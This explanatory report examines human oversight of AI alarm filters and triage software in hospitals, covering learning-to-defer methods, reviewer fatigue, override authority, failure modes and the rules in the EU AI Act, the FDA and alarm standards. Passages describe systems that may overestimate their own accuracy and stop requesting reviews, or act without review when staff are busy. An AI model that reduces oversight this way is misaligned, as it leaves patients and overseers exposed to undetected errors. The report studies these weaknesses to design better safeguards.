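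The other addition is a review after every cardiac arrest, unexpected death or emergency move to intensive care, in which someone looks for alarms that the filter suppressed in the 24 hours before the event. The children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia had roughly six emergencies a week, so at an hour each the reviews would take about six hours a week. They would find a fatal miss that the random audit has only a 6% chance of including.

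Tracing can also mislead, because a patient whose monitor sounds all day will have suppressed alarms before any emergency, whether or not they were warnings. The reviewer needs to compare these alarms with those from similar patients who had no emergency. Tracing also misses patients whom a nurse happened to rescue in time.

### Learning to defer

The simplest rule for deciding which cases count as exceptions is to send people the ones the model is least certain about, but a person may be no better at those. With a method called learning to defer, software also estimates how likely the person is to be right, and sends them a case when that would help.

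The basic objective, as set out by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, is to minimise the average of this sum over all cases:

(1 − r) × M + r × H

Here r is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if the model decides. M is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and H is defined the same way for the person. The best rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right.

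When a person has time to review only some cases, they should get the ones where their review helps most. Suppose a nurse has time to check one of three alarms.

| Alarm | Chance the model is right | Chance the nurse is right | Gain from asking the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | none |
| B | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| C | 80% | 98% | 18 points |

A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send alarm A to the nurse, who would do no better than the model. Learning to defer would send the nurse alarm C instead.

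The basic formula counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that gives different errors different weights and limits the number of cases each reviewer receives. In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%.

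To train such a system, developers need past cases that include the data the model would see, the right answer and a person's decision. Many methods for teams need every reviewer's decision on every case. The method by Alves and colleagues needs only one decision per case, which is closer to what an organisation has on file. A hospital that already uses an alarm filter would still have no nurses' decisions for the alarms that the filter suppressed.

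The same gap affects systems that keep learning during use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers some questions itself and sends others to a queue of experts. The system finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few early reviews happen to go well, the system may overestimate its accuracy and stop requesting reviews, leaving its mistakes undetected. The paper's method starts from a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, so the system requests more reviews until it has enough evidence. A random audit of suppressed alarms would provide the same kind of evidence.

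Saketos and colleagues also take the length of the queue into account. Their system sends a case to an expert if the expected penalty for relying on the model is higher than the penalty for adding the case to the queue. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 points and the model is right 96% of the time, so the expected penalty for relying on it is 4. If the queue is short and the penalty for adding the case is 3, the system sends it to an expert. If the queue has grown and that penalty is 6, the system uses the model's answer.

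When the review queue is full, the model decides every new case. That could be tolerable for routine questions, but an alarm filter built this way would act without review when the reviewers were busiest. It would be safer to let an uncertain alarm sound if nobody is free to check it, although this adds noise on a busy ward.

### Tired and overloaded reviewers

People's accuracy also changes during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their method uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers in deciding whether to defer. In simulations with everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than a method that ignored time. But it requires knowing whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, and a hospital may not find out until after the shift.

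*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue by counting how many cases a person has handled. It assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls, and it sets upper and lower limits on the person's workload. On four image datasets, the method's overall accuracy score was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best competing method. When the simulated person stayed accurate throughout, sharing the work had no clear advantage over giving it all to the person or the AI.

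Both methods let the AI decide more when the reviewer is tired. Late in a shift, an alarm filter that works this way could make more decisions without telling the nurse, who is also less likely to notice a problem unprompted when tired. Another reviewer or a break might be better, but the formulas don't include either option.

None of these studies tested its method with working staff, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Saketos and colleagues and *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) both assume that the experts are always right. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), even recent methods that include workload limits mostly learn from stored data.

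The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests why tests with people are necessary. When the AI deferred, clinicians missed more needed treatments than when they worked without it, and they rated cases as slightly harder (1.27 compared with 1.17 on a four-point scale). A system trained on decisions made without AI would therefore overestimate how well clinicians handle the cases it sends them. If cases that seem harder also take longer, it would overestimate how many they can handle.

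In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarine cyber operations that would adjust oversight to the reviewer's workload. The reviewer is a sailor who tracks nearby vessels, prepares weapons and also watches for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked vessels, an open torpedo tube or three manoeuvres in an hour would each count as high load.

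Under high load, the system would raise the threshold for minor alerts. It would lower the threshold when outside connections made an attack more likely, however busy the sailor was. For each alert, it could log it, show the sailor only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send it to experts on shore if the submarine had a connection.

A hospital could estimate workload in a similar way, from the number of patients per nurse, recent admissions and any resuscitation under way. This would go further than the capacity-based thresholds described earlier, which are usually fixed in advance. But such a filter, like a daily alert budget, could hide the most alerts when patients are most ill. Conklin and colleagues' design keeps every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly sends some to the sailor anyway, to discourage blind trust. They have not tested the system,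 which rests on their hypothesis that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts.

### Who may override the system?

*AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report (Wells and Park, 2026), opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. An AI scheduling system has given her a shift she asked not to work, and after a week of asking, she has found nobody who can override it. Wells and Park also say that nurses often receive no guidance on who is responsible when an AI tool makes a mistake.

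Susan's problem is with a rota, which matters here because rotas determine how many alarms a ward can answer. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same report, says nurses blamed scheduling software called Timpani for leaving an intensive care unit badly short-staffed. If nobody on duty could correct such a rota, the ward might also need someone who could change its alert settings that night.

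Risk scores can be hard to change. Advisory Board (2024) reports a survey in which 40% of nurses at facilities with automated risk predictions said they could not adjust the scores to reflect their own judgement. A nurse can still call a doctor about a patient with a low score, but if the score determines the patient's place in a queue, the patient stays near the bottom unless the doctor acts.

Hospital managers tend to start from the staff shortage. According to OR Manager (2025), hospital leaders see AI as a way to support nurses by automating paperwork and screening patients in advance. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, for example, an AI system contacts patients before surgery, and nurses later review the information it collects. Wells and Park call the nursing shortage a myth. OR Manager also reports that nurses' unions want protection for nurses who override AI.

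The American Nurses Association goes further, saying that nurses must have the final authority in all care decisions, HIT Consultant reports. This is hard to apply to suppressed alarms because nurses can't overrule a decision they never saw. Calling them the final authority could also make them responsible for 5,000 decisions a week made without their knowledge. The authority is more useful if the screen shows how many alarms the filter has suppressed for each patient and lets the nurse restore them.

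There is also a case for limiting nurses' ability to turn off warnings, because doing so may remove them for colleagues who rely on them. One solution is to let any nurse immediately restore a patient's alarms or move a patient up the queue, but require a second person's agreement to suppress more alarms. Someone on every shift, including nights, would also need the authority to switch off the whole filter.

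The people who set these rules need to know what happens when an alert arrives. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says a hospital redesigning its emergency department should involve a triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises in computer systems (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He also warns that a new tool can add to nurses' work without solving their problem.

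### When the system fails

A filter can fail by letting every alarm through. If it had been suppressing 70% of them, staff would suddenly hear more than three times as many. The hospital could limit the surge by switching to monitor settings it has already tested, such as a longer delay before a small dip in oxygen triggers an alarm. It also has to know where extra staff would come from.

A filter that silences everything is more dangerous, because staff could mistake the failure for a quiet night. The Rotterdam design turns bedside sound back on only when the connection is lost. Sending a test alarm through the whole chain on every shift would catch more faults. The screen could also show when the software last calculated a risk score, so that staff can tell a low score from a missing one.

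Once staff notice a fault in the triage software, they can return a radiology worklist to order of arrival. Until then, a maximum-wait rule can limit the delay for scans that the software has wrongly moved down.

Reviewers may also be unavailable, for example because they are ill or busy with an emergency. Alves and colleagues point out that when a model is trained together with the rule for deferring cases to people, the training does little to improve the model on the cases it will defer, so it does worst on them. If no reviewer is available, the model has to decide those cases anyway. They therefore train the model and the rule separately, and set workload limits at the time of use according to who is on duty.

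Staff also need practice working without the filter. Conklin and colleagues propose that the sailor review more alerts directly during quiet periods to keep up their skills. A ward could do the same by turning the filter off for a few planned hours when enough nurses are on duty.

### Where the saved time goes

A hospital can easily overestimate how much time a filter saves, because nurses do not answer every alarm. If they would have spent a minute on each of the 5,000 suppressed alarms, the filter saves 83 hours a week. If they would have answered only a quarter of them, roughly the share that got a prompt response in the Dutch newborn unit, it saves about 21 hours.

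The random audit, the extra checks near the threshold and the tracing of serious events would together also take about 21 hours. The filter could still be worthwhile, because nurses would face fewer interruptions and patients would sleep better. But a hospital that cut posts because it expected to save 83 hours would have no time for the audit and less time for patients than before.

The German screening study offers a larger saving. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Many screening programmes are short of radiologists and may find this attractive.

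Programmes would also lose their main check on the tag. A random audit of 5% of the tagged mammograms would take about 84 hours and find, on average, one of the 20 cancers that radiologists found by reading all of them. They would have to rely mostly on looking back at the earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer.

The consultancy McKinsey argues in *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* that nurses should spend saved time on clinical judgement and patients. Its example is Mercy Health, which cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83%. If the notes took 20 minutes, each nurse would save about 17 minutes a shift, enough for one sepsis check.

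Hospitals can also use the time saved to cut spending. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that Montefiore Hospital in New York is replacing a dozen nurses through a contract with Datavant, a company known for its heavy use of AI. The nurses' union says this breaks protections its members won in a strike. These nurses reviewed insurance claims and did not answer alarms, so the case does not show that hospitals cut bedside staff after installing an alarm filter. Still, it is a reason nurses may want a written promise about how saved time will be used before they help introduce one.

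### Can oversight make a flawed tool look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks human oversight can do harm even when everyone means well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies nevertheless make it seem acceptable to use a flawed algorithm, and that they shift the blame for its errors from the institution that chose it to the person overseeing it.

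Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to a hospital that defends a weak filter by saying that a nurse always makes the final decision. The AI's misses misled even experienced breast screening readers, and a ward nurse has far less time to look. Green proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before deploying the algorithm.

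People do sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Alves and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a US child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The German safety net also shows that people and AI can correct each other when the person gives an opinion first and the alert then points to a specific place.

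But the hotline workers handled every call and had information that the algorithm lacked. A nurse cannot use what they know about a patient to check an alarm that never sounds. The reply is therefore convincing when a person sees each case, but much weaker when a filter hides cases, even if staff can override it. For suppressed alarms, Green's demand for evidence seems right. A hospital could provide some of that evidence by secretly adding alarms known to have been wrongly suppressed to the audit and counting how many the reviewer finds.

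An audit also protects patients only if the hospital acts on a bad result. The hospital could decide in advance to switch the filter off if a week's 300 checks find two misses, and to keep it off until someone has found the cause. If the filter really missed 50 alarms a week, this rule would stop it in about 80% of weeks. At ten misses a week, the rule would stop it in about 12% of weeks, so a hospital that considered ten too many would need more checks or a stricter rule.

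## What do laws and standards require?

Laws and standards place most of their duties on the companies that make the software. A hospital that switches off its alarm filter after a bad audit is following a rule it wrote itself. The European Union's most detailed rules on human oversight do not yet apply.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its oversight duties cover systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns design. The provider, usually the maker, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

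- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

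For an alarm filter, a safe state presumably means the alarms sound again. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since training does not reliably prevent the bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to create a risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell staff before introducing it.

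The same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. A hospital must therefore give someone the authority to overrule the filter, but it decides how many people do this and how much time they get.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when?

Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for sending ambulances, and triaging emergency patients. It also lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in oil refining.

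A system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. Software that monitors vital signs or informs a diagnosis generally needs that approval, so this rule should cover most bedside alarm filters, sepsis scores and scan-triage tools.

In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for both groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

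| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including emergency calls and patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so makers and hospitals still have no official standard for what counts as effective oversight.

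The Act also has a grace period, and the amendments clarified which systems it covers, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital that installs a filter in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26.

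In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. If the proposal became law, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer directly cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### May software move a scan down the list?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a specific regulation for scan-triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) places this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Makers need FDA clearance before they sell it.

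The regulation describes software that notifies clinicians about time-sensitive scans but does not remove cases from the reading queue. The usual standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". The regulation doesn't expressly forbid lowering a case's priority. But software that sent apparently normal scans to the back of the queue would probably not fit this description, because the usual process would no longer be the default for those scans.

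Flagging some scans can delay review of the others. The FDA lists this among the risks, which it relies on testing and labelling to control. The regulation requires makers to show that the triage is effective, and gives faster review of the prioritised scans as an example of a suitable measure. It does not expressly require them to report how much longer the other patients wait.

The mammogram software cmTriage, for example, marks an exam "Suspicious" or leaves the field blank, according to the maker's summary, which the FDA (2019) published with its clearance. Every exam stays in a first-in, first-out queue, but radiologists can sort their list by the mark if their worklist software allows it. At the default setting, cmTriage catches 93% of cancers and would flag about 24% of exams in ordinary screening.

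If a radiologist who is busy 90% of the time reads the flagged exams first, the average wait for the other exams rises by about 28%, according to the queue formulas given earlier. The unflagged patients, including the 7% of women with cancer whom the software missed, wait longer even though the software has not lowered the priority of any exam.

The FDA has also refused to loosen its control of such products. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from review before sale under certain conditions. The company argued that radiologists readily detect changes that make such software less safe or effective. The FDA rejected this argument in April 2026, partly because the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. The mammogram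 experiments support the agency's position, since even experienced readers overlooked cancers that the software had missed.

### Alerts that leave no time to check

A 2016 US law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

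The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It therefore regards software such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or an alert for deterioration based on hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, as a device. A filter for heart-monitor alarms would be a device even without time pressure, because it analyses a continuous signal from the patient.

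The guidance is not binding, and it is unclear when less urgent risk scores count as devices. In FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the criterion. A score that staff look at once a day might therefore not be regulated as a device, but the same score sent as an urgent page would be.

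The FDA guidance's description of automation bias, unlike the AI Act's, includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt. The FDA also says the bias increases when action is urgent. Experiments on time pressure gave mixed results, but the FDA's conclusion does not depend on them, because a nurse who has no time to check an alert cannot review it independently, whether or not urgency makes the nurse more trusting.

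The FDA treats a clinician's lack of time as a reason to regulate the software, but it does not require the hospital to give the clinician more time.

### What the alarm standard says

The medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, is voluntary, but makers can use it to show regulators that a device is safe. It bases an alarm's priority on how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how quickly that harm could develop.

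| Possible harm | Before staff usually have time to act | While staff usually still have time to act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no signal |

Priority in this scheme does not depend on the chance that an alarm is false. Ventricular fibrillation remains a high-priority condition even if a third of its alarms are false, as they were in San Francisco. A machine-learning filter estimates that chance, so it may silence an alarm that the standard ranks as highest priority.

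The standard lets staff pause an alarm's sound for a set time or turn it off indefinitely, and the equipment must display an indicator when they do. Hospitals can restrict who may turn alarms off. These safeguards work best when a person silences the alarm and colleagues can see the indicator. If a filter suppresses individual alarms throughout the night, a nurse cannot tell from a permanent "filter on" sign which patients have been affected.

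The standard covers alarm systems that make decisions on their own, including those that use neural networks. The maker must explain in the instructions how such a system changes delays or priorities. But the standard sets no minimum sensitivity for a filter.

### Accreditation and nurse staffing

US hospitals also answer to accreditors. Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) have included the goal that "the hospital improves the safety of clinical alarm systems". Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released* describes the goal's first phase, from 2014, in which hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. From 2016, they also needed policies on matters such as when staff may disable an alarm and who may do so.

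The Joint Commission (2025) says its substantial rewrite for 2026 introduced no new concepts, so the alarm goal probably did not gain a rule on AI filters or staff time. Hospitals that used the older policies to decide who may turn off an alarm could extend them to cover who may change a filter's threshold.

A separate goal, new for 2026, covers whether nurse staffing is adequate and how nurse executives oversee it, according to the law firm McDermott's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*. The American Nurses Association (2025) welcomed the goal and cites one specific minimum, which requires critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals) to have a nurse on duty whenever they have an inpatient. One nurse would meet that minimum regardless of the number of alarms.

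California goes further by legally limiting intensive care nurses to two patients each at all times. The San Francisco units where Drew and colleagues counted alarms in 2013 were already subject to this limit. If each audible alarm took a minute to answer, a nurse there with two patients would still have spent about a quarter of a shift answering them. The ratio limits how many alarms reach each nurse, but reserves no time for answering them or checking a filter.

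### Can a nurse legally override the software?

Article 14 of the AI Act will require makers to let overseers override a high-risk system, and Article 26 will require hospitals to give those overseers authority. These rules protect the people a hospital assigns to oversight, who may not include every nurse on the ward.

In the US, the FDA's device rules govern products and do not give nurses a right to override the devices. The American Nurses Association holds that nurses must have the final authority in care decisions, but this is a professional policy with no legal force of its own.

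More general laws can help in some states. Texas, for example, forbids employers from punishing a nurse who refuses to do something that would break the state's nursing rules, provided the nurse gives that reason at the time. This could protect a nurse who refused to follow a dangerous recommendation from an algorithm, although the law does not mention algorithms. It offers little help with suppressed alarms, because the nurse never sees them.

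### An understaffed night shift

Suppose a ward has 24 monitored patients and four nurses instead of the planned six. During a 12-hour night shift, a machine-learning filter suppresses 700 alarms. The hospital has made the nurse in charge responsible for overseeing the filter, but that nurse also has six patients. Checking every suppressed alarm would take more than 23 hours at two minutes each.

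| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires in this case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from August 2028 | The maker must enable the nurse to understand, override and stop the filter |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from August 2028 | The hospital must give the nurse training, authority and support, and keep the logs |
| FDA device rules | In force in the US | The maker must meet the requirements for medical devices |
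| Joint Commission goals | In effect at accredited US hospitals | The hospital must work to make alarms safer and staff the ward adequately |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Voluntary | The maker must explain how the filter changes delays or priorities |

Article 26 would be the hardest for this hospital to satisfy. The nurse may have the right training and full authority, but a regulator could reasonably say that someone with six patients lacks the "necessary support". The hospital could reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own resources and does not require anyone to check every decision, and that checking a random sample of 30 alarms would take only an hour. The outcome is uncertain until regulators or courts decide such a case.

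The hospital might also respond to the shortage by setting the filter to suppress more alarms. If the maker's instructions allow that setting, the change is probably lawful. If the hospital modifies the filter substantially, beyond what the maker planned for, it could count as the provider under the AI Act and take on the design duties as well.

If a patient dies after the filter has suppressed a real alarm, US rules require the hospital to report the death to the FDA and the maker within ten working days of learning that the device may have contributed. But the hospital will learn this only if someone looks for suppressed alarms after the death, so the duty to report may never arise.

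These rules don't set a minimum amount of staff time for overseeing the filter, or targets for alarm floods like those in the plant standard ISA-18.2. The maker could still set a minimum in the instructions for use. If these required a nurse with no assigned patients to review a sample of suppressed alarms every shift, Article 26 would oblige a European hospital to provide that nurse or stop using the filter. Makers have a commercial reason to leave out such a condition, since the hospitals most interested in a filter are often those with no nurse to spare.
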